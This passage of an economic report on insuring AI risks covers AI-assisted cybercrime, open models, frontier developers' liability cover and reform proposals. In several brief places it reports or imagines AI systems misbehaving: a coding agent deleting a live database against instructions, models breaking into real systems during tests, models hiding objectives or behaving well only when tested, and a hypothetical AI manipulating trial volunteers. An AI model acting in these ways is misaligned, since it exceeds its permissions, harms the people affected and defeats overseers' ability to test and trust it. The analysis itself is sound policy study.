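The hospital's insurer will normally pay first. It can then sue the other companies in the hospital's place, a right called subrogation. If it has a one-in-five chance of identifying the model the thief used, and then a one-in-five chance of winning, it would recover an average of 4 percent of the loss from the model's developer, or $120,000, before legal fees. At those odds it will seldom sue. The thief owes the whole sum, but the insurer can collect only if the police find him and he has the money.

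The hospital's insurer therefore has a strong reason to improve the hospital's security, while the second developer's insurer has little reason to improve the safeguards on the developer's model. Better hospital security helps, but each potential victim has to buy its own, whereas a developer could protect all of them by refusing the criminal once.

### Criminals make past losses a poor guide

Loss records show what criminals have done, which may differ from what they do next. By the 1/√n formula, Japan's 303 breach reports in September would be enough to estimate the monthly rate to within about 6 percent, but October's rate was about five times as high. If each breach cost the same, an insurer that based October's premiums on September's rate would have collected about a fifth of what it needed.

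Criminals also choose their victims, so it is hard to tell whether a precaution prevents crime or diverts it. If burglars avoid a house with an alarm and rob the one next door, the alarm's owner deserves a discount on insurance even though the street has as many burglaries as before. Automation could make diversion less common in cybercrime. An attacker who can try every hospital with little effort has less need to choose among them, so a hospital that fixes its security flaws may prevent an attack instead of diverting it.

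Warnings also go out of date quickly. *Hours To Break In, Months To Blocklist* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the FBI's notice listed 102 internet addresses that attackers had used, and that the security company Arkose Labs matched them to activity at its customers going back to October 1. Arkose's chief executive said attackers have moved on by the time such lists appear, although several of the addresses were still active. An insurer that checked only whether customers blocked known attackers would not learn whether those customers could stop attacks from new addresses.

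A victim may never learn that AI was involved. Today's tools are easy to notice because they generate so much activity, but the NCSC warned that later ones might be stealthier. A human attacker could have exploited the same weaknesses and left much the same damage. The victim's insurer pays in either case, so it has little reason to fund a longer investigation, especially when investigators are scarce. It may record a stolen password without mentioning AI, in which case the loss has no effect on the developer's insurer.

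Insurance can also attract crime, because an insured victim can afford a larger ransom. HardBit, a ransomware gang, asked its victims for their insurance details so that it could set a demand the insurer would pay. AI could spread this problem to smaller companies by making them worth an attacker's time. Max Henderson of Kroll, which sells incident response, thinks AI has made it possible for people working alone to carry out extortion (Hinton, 2026, *Every Month This Year Has Brought More Attacks, Kroll's Incident Chief Says*).

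### Crimes that insurers learned to cover

Insurers have made some crimes insurable without being able to predict criminals, by limiting what anyone could gain from the cover or what the insurer could lose.

An owner is tempted to burn down a building only if the policy pays more than the building is worth to him, so insurers limit payment to the value of the loss. They also investigate suspicious fires, which often leave physical evidence. Theft is even easier to insure, because a burglar gains nothing from the victim's policy and thefts are mostly small, common and unconnected. Some precautions against theft also protect people who don't buy them. The economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt found that hidden transmitters in cars reduced car theft generally, because thieves couldn't tell which cars had one.

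Kidnap insurance is the closest precedent for insuring ransom payments after a cyberattack. Insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling it in the 1930s. The political economist Anja Shortland describes how insurers keep the cover from encouraging kidnapping. Customers must keep the policy secret. The family or employer raises the ransom and claims it back afterwards, so the kidnappers deal with people who have limited cash. The insurer also supplies negotiators who bargain patiently, because a quick, generous payment would raise the next ransom. Only a few insurers and negotiators handle most cases, so each benefits from keeping to these practices.

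Cyber insurers supply negotiators too, but they would find the rest harder to imitate. They compete in a much larger market, and their policies are hard to keep secret because a thief who has copied a company's files may have copied its policy too. Secrecy also wouldn't stop attackers who steal data to sell or to spy.

Insurers needed government support to cover terrorism. The attacks of September 2001 cost them more than $30 billion, and many then excluded terrorism from American business policies. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 required insurers to offer the cover and had the government share the largest losses. Under the present terms, an insurer first bears losses equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the relevant kinds of insurance, and the government pays 80 percent of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and $700 million of losses would bear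 the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The scheme applies only once the industry's losses exceed $200 million, and it doesn't cover losses above $100 billion a year.

Insurers still can't predict when terrorists will strike, but they can limit how many buildings they insure near a likely target. They can't limit losses from software attacks this way, because the victims need not be near each other. Most of the autumn's crimes would not qualify for the scheme either, because the Treasury, which has never certified an attack, must certify that the attacker was trying to coerce the public or influence the government.

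### Models that anyone can download

The NCSC attributed the low cost of the new attacks partly to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers provide unauthorised access to models that run on the developer's own computers, so the developer can still monitor use, close accounts and keep logs for a later lawsuit. If a criminal downloads an open model and runs it himself, the developer can do none of this, and the criminal can remove the model's safeguards.

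Withdrawing software after release achieves little, as ARTEX, a tool that directs AI models, illustrates. Its makers released it in July 2026, and attackers were misusing it within weeks. It disappeared from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, on October 8. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports a count of 8,427 exposed ARTEX control pages up to November 24, of which 7,596 first appeared in the data after the tool's removal from GitHub. Some belonged to researchers, and others may have existed for a while before anyone recorded them. ARTEX is not itself a model, but a developer would have the same trouble recalling a model's weights.

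An insurer could influence a developer of open models only before release, by requiring tests of what the model can do with its safeguards removed. After release, no policyholder controls the risk, so the seventh condition, insurer leverage, fails. Many liability policies cover only claims made during the policy year, so the insurer could stop covering the developer after a year, while criminals kept using the model for as long as it was useful. Victims' insurers can still demand better defences, but they can't make the model safer.

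### Accidents with no attacker

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database, although he had told it not to change anything. Losses like this suit insurers much better than deliberate attacks do, because nobody wanted the data gone and the agent was not trying to get around the backups. An insurer can test the same agent thousands of times on a copy of the database, and a limit on what the agent may delete will keep working.

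| AI risk | Whose intention | Outlook for insurers |
|---|---|---|
| A deployer's agent deletes data or pays wrong refunds | Nobody's | Good, apart from faults in a shared model |
| An outsider tricks a deployer's agent into sending money | A stranger's | Fair, if the deployer caps payments |
| A criminal misuses a model that a frontier developer runs | A stranger's | Fair for the victim's insurer, poor for influencing the developer |
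| A criminal uses a downloaded model | A stranger's | Fair for the victim's insurer, with no influence after release |
| A company uses AI to defraud its customers | The policyholder's | None; insurers exclude it |
| A frontier model breaks into outside systems during a test | No person's | Uncertain |

The last case is hard to classify as deliberate misuse or accident. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly using basic techniques. No employee intended this, so the developers could reasonably claim that the break-ins were accidents. They also had the models and their logs, which investigators of ordinary cyberattacks rarely get.

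Insurers care about intent largely because criminals adapt to precautions, and an AI model might too. If a model behaved well whenever it recognised a test but otherwise looked for ways around its restrictions, its past record would mislead an insurer as a criminal's would, even though no person had meant any harm.

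## Insurance at OpenAI and Anthropic: possible losses and insurers' influence

If a frontier model caused a disaster, the victims and their insurers would seek compensation from its developer. OpenAI and Anthropic have some liability insurance, but apparently far too little to cover the worst losses their models could cause. They are also rich enough to do without most of the insurance they have, which limits what an insurer can demand of them.

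### What cover the companies hold

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon, though one person told the paper that the real figure was much lower. Everyone the paper spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI could lose in the lawsuits against it (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits*, 2025). The $300 million figure is also more than a year old.

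The press reports give no limit for Anthropic's cover, but it fell short of one large loss. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit by authors, and a federal judge approved the deal in July 2026 (Claims Journal, *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit*, 2026). Insurance did not pay the whole sum, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The company used some of its own money, though EconoFact found it unclear how much. A policy with a $300 million limit would have paid at most a fifth of the settlement.

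Both companies have considered relying more on their investors' money. By October 2025 OpenAI had raised $60 billion and Anthropic $32 billion, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). Briefly's *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reports that OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive insurer.

Trout describes the ordinary policies that matter most for frontier developers. Technology errors and omissions cover may pay if a negligently built agent gives false information or writes faulty code. General liability cover may pay if a model built into a physical product injures someone, and a few cyber policies may pay if an agent creates a security hole. Brokers told him that developers' and customers' policies together would probably cover most AI losses so far. He is almost certain that these policies exclude warlike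 acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Several of the disasters that people fear most from frontier models fall under one of these exclusions.

### What Anthropic told investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) quotes its warning that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than any one insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, could afford to cover. Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026) reports Anthropic's further warning that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that insurers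 might lack the expertise as well as the money.

Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus, partly because shareholders can sue if they leave something out. The warning is therefore weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but it does show that a frontier developer with good access to brokers does not count on insurance to pay for one.

Sellers reports that Anthropic also disclosed giving uncapped indemnities, which are promises to reimburse another party for certain losses with no fixed maximum. Software companies commonly give their customers such promises for copyright claims. In the earlier pharmacy example, a contract capped what the developer owed the deployer at $60,000. An uncapped indemnity covering that claim would have left the developer paying its share in full. This gives the developer more reason to prevent the loss, but it makes the insurer's task harder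 because, if thousands of customers hold the same promise, one court ruling could let all of them collect on it.

Anthropic also wrote in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". An outside inspector would face the same difficulty and would start with less access than Anthropic's own staff.

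### How much insurers could pay

The largest liability and property policies ever written, for airlines and nuclear operators, have limits in the low billions of dollars. Some companies hold several such policies, and Trout estimates that a single company could insure at most about $20 billion. OpenAI's reported cover is 1.5 percent of that.

At $10 million in compensation per death, 2,000 deaths would use up $20 billion. The Fukushima accident did more than $80 billion of damage to the public. California's frontier AI law counts a loss of $1 billion as catastrophic, so commercial insurers could cover the smaller losses that the law considers catastrophic but not the larger ones.

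American property and casualty insurers had a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion in 2023. Surplus is what remains of an insurer's assets after it sets aside money for expected claims, and insurers use it to pay for bad years. A $20 billion loss would take less than 2 percent of that surplus, but the same money also backs every other policy the industry has written. Trout doubts that the limits on all those policies add up to more than about ten times the surplus, though his rough estimate in a footnote is $30 trillion to $45 trillion, or 27 to 41 times the surplus. On either figure, insurers have committed the same money many times over, and they could not let AI developers use much of it without putting other customers at risk.

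### One faulty model, thousands of claims

Insurers can use the same money to back many policies because their customers' losses mostly happen at different times. Businesses that deploy the same model may have losses at the same time. When a developer releases an update, every business using that version gets the same weights, including any new fault, often on the same day.

If an insurer covers 10,000 deployers and each has a 1 percent chance of a $1 million claim this year, the insurer's expected loss is $100 million.

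- If each deployer makes its own mistakes, the insurer will pay about 100 claims, and very rarely more than 130. It needs about $30 million in reserve above the expected loss.
- If the 1 percent chance comes from a fault in the shared model, the insurer will probably pay nothing. But in one year out of a hundred it will owe all 10,000 customers $10 billion, so it needs $9.9 billion in reserve.

Investors who tie up money in an insurer want a return on it. At 10 percent a year, the reserve costs $300 per customer in the first case and $99,000 in the second. The expected loss is $10,000 per customer in both cases, but an insurer facing the second would have to charge more than ten times as much. Few deployers would pay that, so the insurer would more likely cut its limits or exclude the risk.

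Real portfolios will fall between these extremes. Deployers use different instructions, permissions and human checks, so a fault that ruins one may do no harm to another. A developer can also withdraw a bad update within hours. But even if the fault in the shared model had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring each year, it would still cost $10 billion if it occurred.

Reinsurance helps less than usual with AI losses. Reinsurers steady an insurer's results by pooling its risks with those of insurers elsewhere, but those insurers' customers may use the same AI model. CSIS compares the problem to terrorism and pandemics. According to AllMind AI's *AI is too risky to insure*, Aon has said that insurers could absorb a single AI loss of $400 million but not thousands of losses at once.

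Fire insurers dealt with city fires by limiting how much they insured on one block. An insurer could likewise limit how many of its customers depend on one developer. If its customers were spread evenly over five developers' models, a fault in one developer's model would affect a fifth of them, and the worst loss in the example would fall from $10 billion to $2 billion. The insurer would first have to know which model each customer uses, and CSIS finds that insurers cannot see this. Customers may also switch models partway through the policy year.

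Deployers and their insurers would recover some of these losses by suing the developer. The developer's insurer has more protection than theirs, because liability policies often treat all lawsuits over one error as a single claim with a single limit. With a $300 million limit, the developer's insurance could then pay the 10,000 deployers $30,000 each, or 3 percent of what they lost. The rest would come from the developer's own money or stay with the deployers and their insurers.

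This also gives the developer's insurer less reason to promote safety. Once a loss passes $300 million, the insurer pays the same amount whether the total loss is $400 million or $40 billion. It benefits from precautions that make a large accident less likely, but it has no financial reason to pay for precautions that would only keep such an accident from becoming a catastrophe.

### What a discount is worth

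This estimate of how much a safety discount could influence a frontier developer assumes that $300 million of cover costs 3 percent of the limit, or $9 million, each year. Trout uses 2 to 3 percent as a rough average for American property and casualty insurance. Insurers might charge several times as much for a risk they understand poorly, so the table also shows a rate of 20 percent.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The table compares each premium with four times that figure, about $67 billion a year.

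| Cover | Assumed rate | Yearly premium | Share of revenue | Value of a 20 percent discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | 3 percent | $9 million | 0.013 percent | $1.8 million |
| $300 million | 20 percent | $60 million | 0.09 percent | $12 million |
| $20 billion | 3 percent | $600 million | 0.9 percent | $120 million |
| $20 billion | 20 percent | $4 billion | 6 percent | $800 million |

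A $9 million premium equals about 70 minutes of Anthropic's revenue. A 20 percent discount would save the company $1.8 million, or about 14 minutes of revenue. If a precaution delayed a release by one week and cost the company 1 percent of that week's sales, it would lose about $13 million, about seven times the discount. Saving on the premium would therefore not be a good reason for an executive to change a release.

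In the last two rows, a discount of $120 million would pay for a substantial safety team, and one of $800 million would get the board's attention. Premiums are currently too small to matter mainly because the policies are small. But Trout thinks $20 billion is the most coverage any company could buy, and no developer has reported holding close to that much.

### When a refusal would matter

An insurer that cannot influence a developer through price can still refuse to cover it. Refusal influences the developer only if it needs the policy for something else.

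Oil tankers are the clearest case, because nearly every major oil terminal requires a tanker to carry protection and indemnity insurance, which pays for spills, collisions and injuries, before it can dock. According to CSIS, the United States and its European allies used this requirement in 2012, when their sanctions cut off insurance for ships carrying Iranian crude. Iran's oil exports fell sharply. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, the withdrawal of war-risk cover helped to stop ships from using the Strait of Hormuz.

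The tanker case shows how powerful an insurance requirement can be, but governments used that power in 2012 for foreign policy rather than safety. Other sanctions on Iran also contributed to the fall in exports. A rich enough buyer could also manage without the insurers, as Japan did that year when its government guaranteed cover for the country's tankers so they could keep importing Iranian oil.

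Frontier developers face a weaker version of the terminal's rule. Many businesses will not deal with a supplier that cannot prove it is insured, and Trout calls general liability and cyber policies practically a prerequisite for selling to large companies. A developer that lost those policies might lose some of its best customers, so its insurers have more leverage than they would from the premium alone.

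But customers ask for the insurance that protects them. A bank that buys access to a model wants to know that the developer can pay if the model leaks the bank's data. It has much less reason to ask whether the developer is covered for a biological attack that harms other people. The developer can satisfy the bank with an ordinary policy that excludes the worst disasters, and perhaps with no policy at all if its accounts show enough cash.

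Large policies could also give insurers influence. OpenAI's reported cover is up to three times the roughly $100 million at which, by Trout's account, insurers start to give a policy special attention. If its insurers spent half of a $9 million annual premium on inspection, as Hartford did with boilers, the $4.5 million a year would pay for a small team of specialists. No cyber insurer could afford that for a $2,500 policy. However, insurers usually divide large policies among themselves. If ten companies each held $30 million of OpenAI's risk, none would reach Trout's threshold, and each would be tempted to leave inspection to the others. Nuclear insurers avoided this problem by pooling their money and sharing one staff of engineers.

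Insurers that refuse to cover a listed developer after examining it might also put pressure on it by alarming investors. Anthropic planned to raise around $61 billion from its share sale, according to Law360's *AI Giant Anthropic Launches Plans For Estimated $61B IPO*. Investors' influence over Anthropic would still be limited, because its co-founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

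Insurers may find it easier to influence directors and executives than the company. Directors' and officers' insurance pays when shareholders or others sue them personally, and few of them could comfortably cover such a claim themselves. Sellers reports that Anthropic disclosed that the cost of this insurance is rising. An insurer could require better safety oversight before renewing the policy. But most such suits concern what a company told its investors, so the insurer might care more about the wording of a safety report than about the model's safety.

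### Captives

A developer that needs proof of insurance but dislikes an insurer's conditions can set up a captive, an insurance company that it owns. The developer pays premiums to the captive, which pays the developer's claims.

A captive that charged a developer 3 percent of a $1 billion limit would collect $30 million a year. It would need about 33 years to collect enough for one full claim, so the developer would have to put in most of the money at the start. The captive could offer a discount for safer models, but the developer would only be paying less to a company it owns. The captive could also threaten to refuse cover, but its managers answer to the developer.

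A captive's money is separate from its parent's other funds, so some of it may still be there for victims if the parent goes bankrupt. A captive also keeps one company's claims records in one place. If it passes part of the risk to outside reinsurers, they may ask the questions an ordinary insurer would. Without reinsurance, no outside insurer loses money when the developer is careless, and the seventh condition, insurer leverage, fails completely. In a mutual owned by several rival developers, by contrast, each member would pay for the others' accidents.

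The way data centres are insured suggests that AI companies could easily turn to captives. *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* (Naik, 2026) reports that captives, a form of self-insurance long associated with mining and oil, are changing the market for physical risks. Large cloud companies may begin to bypass insurers entirely, according to *AI Data Centers Are Too Big to Insure* (International Business Times, 2026). Insurers understand fire and storm damage to buildings better than other losses because they have long records, trained inspectors and written codes. If the largest AI companies stop buying insurance even for that damage, insurers' skill at inspection will not be enough to keep those companies as customers for liability cover.

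### Are the developers judgment-proof?

Many arguments for making AI developers buy insurance start from the worry that developers are judgment-proof, meaning they couldn't pay all the damages they owed. An insurer would lose money in a disaster even if the developer avoided paying damages by going bankrupt.

In 2025, Trout asked which developers could survive a sudden $20 billion liability. He had no doubt that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, as each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. He thought smaller start-ups would probably fail, leaving victims with partial payment. He placed OpenAI and Anthropic in between, because they might be able to raise more money if the disaster did not scare their investors away.

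His figures for Anthropic, about $2 billion in yearly revenue and a $60 billion valuation, are now badly out of date. By October 2026 it had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. A $20 billion liability would take about 15 percent of that. The company reported a net loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026, but this came from revaluing notes as its share price rose, and more cash came in than went out. It has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, so it could run short of money sooner than one would expect from its cash on hand.

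Anthropic is therefore judgment-proof only for losses larger than insurers could cover. For example, $131 billion would pay for 13 percent of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

A precaution that costs $500 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of such a catastrophe from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 would prevent an average of $1 billion of harm a year, so it is worth buying. The developer, which can lose only $131 billion, would save an average of $131 million a year and would not buy it on financial grounds alone. With $20 billion of insurance added, the insurer's expected payments would fall by $20 million a year, which is the most it could offer as a discount. The two savings together come to $151 million, still far less than the precaution costs. Insurers have too little money to make up the difference where the developer's incentive falls furthest short.

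Trout himself points out that real companies have more to lose than their cash. A bankrupt developer's owners would also lose all its future profits, and its leaders may care about the people harmed. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if they had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. He had argued in earlier work that judgment-proofness was the industry's main distortion, and he was surprised to conclude that it wasn't.

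He now gives more weight to competition between developers. Preventing rare disasters attracts few customers, so a developer that spends heavily on it may fall behind. He cites reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release, and a survey in which 70 percent of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. An insurer is outside this competition, so it could require the same minimum precautions from every developer it covers.

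The race also makes an insurer easier to ignore. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A company that believes this will pay a higher premium or go without insurance rather than accept a long delay. It would have to take an insurer's conditions seriously only if it could not sell or train its models without the policy.

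## Proposals to make insurance work for frontier AI

Insurers have little power over a frontier developer that can do without a policy. A law making insurance compulsory would give them some, and several proposals start with such a law. Others aim to provide other missing conditions, such as loss records, a limit on the worst loss, or clear rules about who must pay.

### A narrow insurance mandate

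Trout, whose employer sells AI insurance, proposes requiring insurance from only the few frontier developers, and only for specified catastrophes. Each developer would have to carry at least about $2 billion of liability cover. The policy could not exclude critical infrastructure failures or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. The insurer would need a high financial rating, and a developer could not use a captive insurer that covered only its parent company.

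Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't sell this cover. Trout's industry contacts suggested that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of it, for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. He doesn't expect them to offer much more than $500 million, so he wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, and to threaten to force insurers into a joint pool if the developers can't agree. A mutual would return any surplus to its members and could borrow their engineers. The mutual or the pool would probably be the only seller, so no rival could take its customers after it had paid to make them safer.

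Trout thinks a broad mandate would achieve much less. It would cover many developers and deployers for all kinds of harm, with limits of about $100 million. Several insurers would compete for the business, and because no single policy would justify much research, they would wait for claims instead. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and the largest companies would insure themselves through captives. The mandate would then mostly cover everyday accidents, which companies already have commercial reasons to prevent.

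At an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the coverage limit, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. That is at most 0.3 percent of Anthropic's current revenue, so a discount would hardly influence the company. The insurer's power would come from its right to refuse cover, since a developer without a policy would be breaking the law. But a government might not let one insurer shut down a leading AI company, and Trout doesn't want a shortage of cover to halt AI development.

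The mandate would give insurers leverage, the seventh condition, but it would not show them which precautions work. Trout answers that an insurer can require a specific protection, such as a defence against hidden instructions that hijack a model, without pricing each developer precisely.

A mutual also could not average out its losses over only five members, because one full claim would use up two to three years of everyone's premiums. Its members would own the body that inspects them, and all of them might prefer lenient rules. Trout sees a related danger in negligence law. Courts mostly compare a company with its industry's usual practice, so a sole insurer could keep claims down by keeping that practice lax. He therefore favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm it causes even if it was careful.

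### Industry pools and federal reinsurance

A $2 billion policy would not pay for a catastrophe that cost $100 billion. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes three layers:

- compulsory private liability insurance for frontier developers;
- a pool run by the industry for recurring losses short of a catastrophe;
- federally backed reinsurance for the most extreme losses.

He draws on American schemes for nuclear accidents, terrorism, crop failure, floods and medical malpractice. The layers are meant to meet the fourth condition, that losses be bounded, by moving the largest losses from insurers to taxpayers.

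CSIS recommends a similar federal backstop, an incident database, licensed private verifiers and a working group on exclusions. It wants Congress to prepare the backstop now but start it only once there are enough loss data to design it well. CSIS cites a July 2026 report that sketches about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. The report's 37 co-authors include people at AIUC, the broker Aon, Anthropic and OpenAI. If the pool were $20 billion and five developers shared it equally, each would owe up to $4 billion for a rival's disaster. Stetler's pool would have them share only smaller losses.

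CSIS models its backstop on the Price-Anderson Act, although that Act has had no federal layer since 1982. CSIS argues that a backstop that never paid out would cost nothing, but the promise of federal money could make developers and insurers less careful long before any disaster. Trout thinks a well-designed scheme could charge them for the extreme risk they create, while a badly designed one would cause severe moral hazard. To set that charge, the government would need an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, which insurers don't have.

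### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could provide some of the money instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that each developer sell bonds through a separate legal entity, which keeps the investors' money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly return. If a defined catastrophe occurs, the entity uses some or all of their money to pay for the damage.

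The proposal assumes a yearly expected loss of 2 percent and adds four to six times that for uncertainty, so investors would earn 10 to 14 percent. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. That total is at most a quarter of what Trout would require from one developer. The history of frontier AI is also too short to rule out an expected loss much higher than 2 percent.

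Investors need to know exactly which event would cost them their money.

| What triggers payment | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages | It ties payment to legal responsibility | Victims and investors may wait years |
| A measurable event occurs, such as an AI gaining control of resources above a set amount | Payment is fast | The event may be harmless, or a real disaster may not match the definition |
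| AI losses across the industry pass a set total | Nobody has to prove which developer was at fault | A careful developer's bond pays for a careless rival's accident |

The 2026 tests in which models broke into real computer systems show how hard it would be to write a measurable trigger. A trigger based on unauthorised access might have paid out although the damage was small, while one based on financial damage would not have paid out, even though the break-ins were a warning. AI Frontiers suggests combining two triggers, so that a technical failure sets the money aside and a court later decides whether to release it. This would protect investors from a false alarm, but victims would still have to wait for the court.

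Bonds would bring in money from outside the insurance industry, but bondholders do not inspect anything. The proposal instead relies on an independent safety index to raise or lower each developer's payments. Whoever compiled the index would need the tests and written standards that insurers also lack. Buyers might also be scarce, because an AI catastrophe would probably lower the value of the AI shares they own.

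### Making up for missing records

CSIS considers an incident database the cheapest of its four recommendations and the one the others depend on. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would run it, following the model of aviation, where pilots and air traffic controllers send NASA tens of thousands of reports of near misses and other problems each year. NASA removes their names, and they get some protection from penalties. Companies could report AI incidents on similar terms, and Congress would require reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure.

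The database would help insurers of deployers most, because deployers' mistakes happen often enough to be counted. CSIS says companies can share details of AI incidents more safely than details of software flaws, since an attacker learns little from reading about a false invoice. This is less true of frontier models, because a report on how somebody defeated a model's safeguards against helping with weapons could be as useful to an attacker as details of a software flaw.

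The working group CSIS proposes would also mainly help deployers. State insurance commissioners would agree on how broad AI exclusions may be, identify the losses those exclusions leave uncovered, and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each policy covers AI. Lloyd's began requiring this for cyber losses in 2019.

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) suggest copying a US Treasury terrorism exercise to estimate losses from catastrophes that have no past record. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers must estimate what they would pay. The 2026 scenario combines a cargo plane exploding over data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

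A scenario exercise for AI would show insurers where their losses could accumulate, and writing the scenarios might reveal dangers nobody had considered. However, the exercise would estimate only the size of a loss, not its probability. If insurers agreed that a certain attack would cost $50 billion, the expected loss would be $50 million a year at an annual probability of 1 in 1,000 and $500 million at 1 in 100.

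### Licensed verifiers or insurers

Finally, CSIS recommends that governments license private organisations to check AI systems against safety standards. These verifiers would give insurers the inspector that the second condition requires. The non-profit Fathom developed the idea and paid for CSIS's research. Connecticut has authorised a pilot with up to five verifiers from July 2027. Companies may choose whether to take part, and passing a check will count in their favour in court.

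Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their verifiers, the same conflict of interest that discredited the credit-rating agencies. A government could withdraw the licence of a lenient verifier, but it would need the expertise it hoped to avoid building in order to recognise leniency. Weil would make the insurer the verifier. The insurer could hire the same specialists but would lose money if they were wrong. The government would only have to set a minimum amount of cover and check that the insurer could pay claims.

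CSIS replies that verifiers would stay honest because they would need public licences and could not own shares in the companies they check. It adds that an insurer relying on a verifier's report would still have its own money at stake. The ban on owning shares is sensible, but verifiers would still be paid by the companies they check. A regulator could remove more of the conflict of interest by choosing each developer's verifier itself.

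Weil's plan has the opposite weakness. He concedes that when a loss is too large for an insurer to pay, the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore require insurers to publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and he would keep public oversight of the most extreme risks. He also argues that many precautions against ordinary losses, such as containing models during tests and protecting them from theft, would help prevent catastrophes. This is plausible for security failures but less so for a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do great harm.

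### Punitive damages for near misses

Developers could not pay for the largest losses, so liability for compensation deters harm only up to the amount that they and their insurers could pay. If a catastrophe destroyed the courts, nobody could sue.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes making developers pay for the danger earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and, when it can't find enough volunteers honestly, manipulates people into joining. Some suffer severe side effects and sue. The developer would compensate them and pay punitive damages, because the system's deceit suggests that it could have done far worse.

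If a possible catastrophe would cost L, and about k near misses occur for every catastrophe, the punitive damages for each near miss should be roughly

L / k.

In the previous section, a precaution cost $500 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. It prevented $1 billion of expected harm a year, but the developer and its insurer together saved only $151 million. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe and the precaution halves both, near misses fall from an average of two a year to one. If courts charge the developer $1 billion for each near miss, it saves $1 billion a year in expected damages by spending $500 million, so it has a good financial reason to take the precaution.

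The result depends on how common near misses are and how much the developer can pay. The table does not include what the developer would owe after the catastrophe itself.

| Near misses per catastrophe | Punitive damages for each | Yearly saving if the developer can pay $131 billion | Yearly saving if it can pay $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 100 | $10 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
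| 10 | $100 billion | $1 billion | $200 million |

With ten near misses per catastrophe, the poorer developer would no longer save enough to justify the precaution. Weil's method is harder to apply to larger catastrophes. He cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. With ten near misses, a loss of that size would mean damages of $1.6 trillion per near miss, which no developer could pay. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that his method fails if a danger gives no warning. If near misses turn out to be rare, he would consider requiring government approval for models, as for new drugs.

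The calculation also assumes that measures that reduce near misses reduce catastrophes in the same proportion. But a developer could hide near misses instead of preventing them, or train a model in a way that stopped small acts of deceit but not longer-term deception. Weil recognises that a model more aware of its situation might wait for a better opportunity. In either case, the developer would owe less in punitive damages because it had removed the warning signs.

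Courts would also have to estimate L and k. If a judge thought there were 100 near misses per catastrophe when there were actually 1,000, the damages would be ten times too high. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the drug trial's victims received $10 million, a punitive award of $1 billion would be 100 times that.

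If courts accepted such awards, insurers would have more frequent losses to learn from, which would help with the first condition. But some states, including California and New York, don't let insurers pay punitive damages. Developers there would have to pay the awards themselves, which would preserve their incentive to be careful but give their insurers no extra reason to inspect.

### Where the law stands

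Congress has passed none of the main proposals on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that were under discussion in early December. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would help with the fifth condition by settling who must pay when, for example, a model breaks into an outsider's computers during a test. The victim would still have to show which model did it, and the rule might not cover crimes that people commit with a model.

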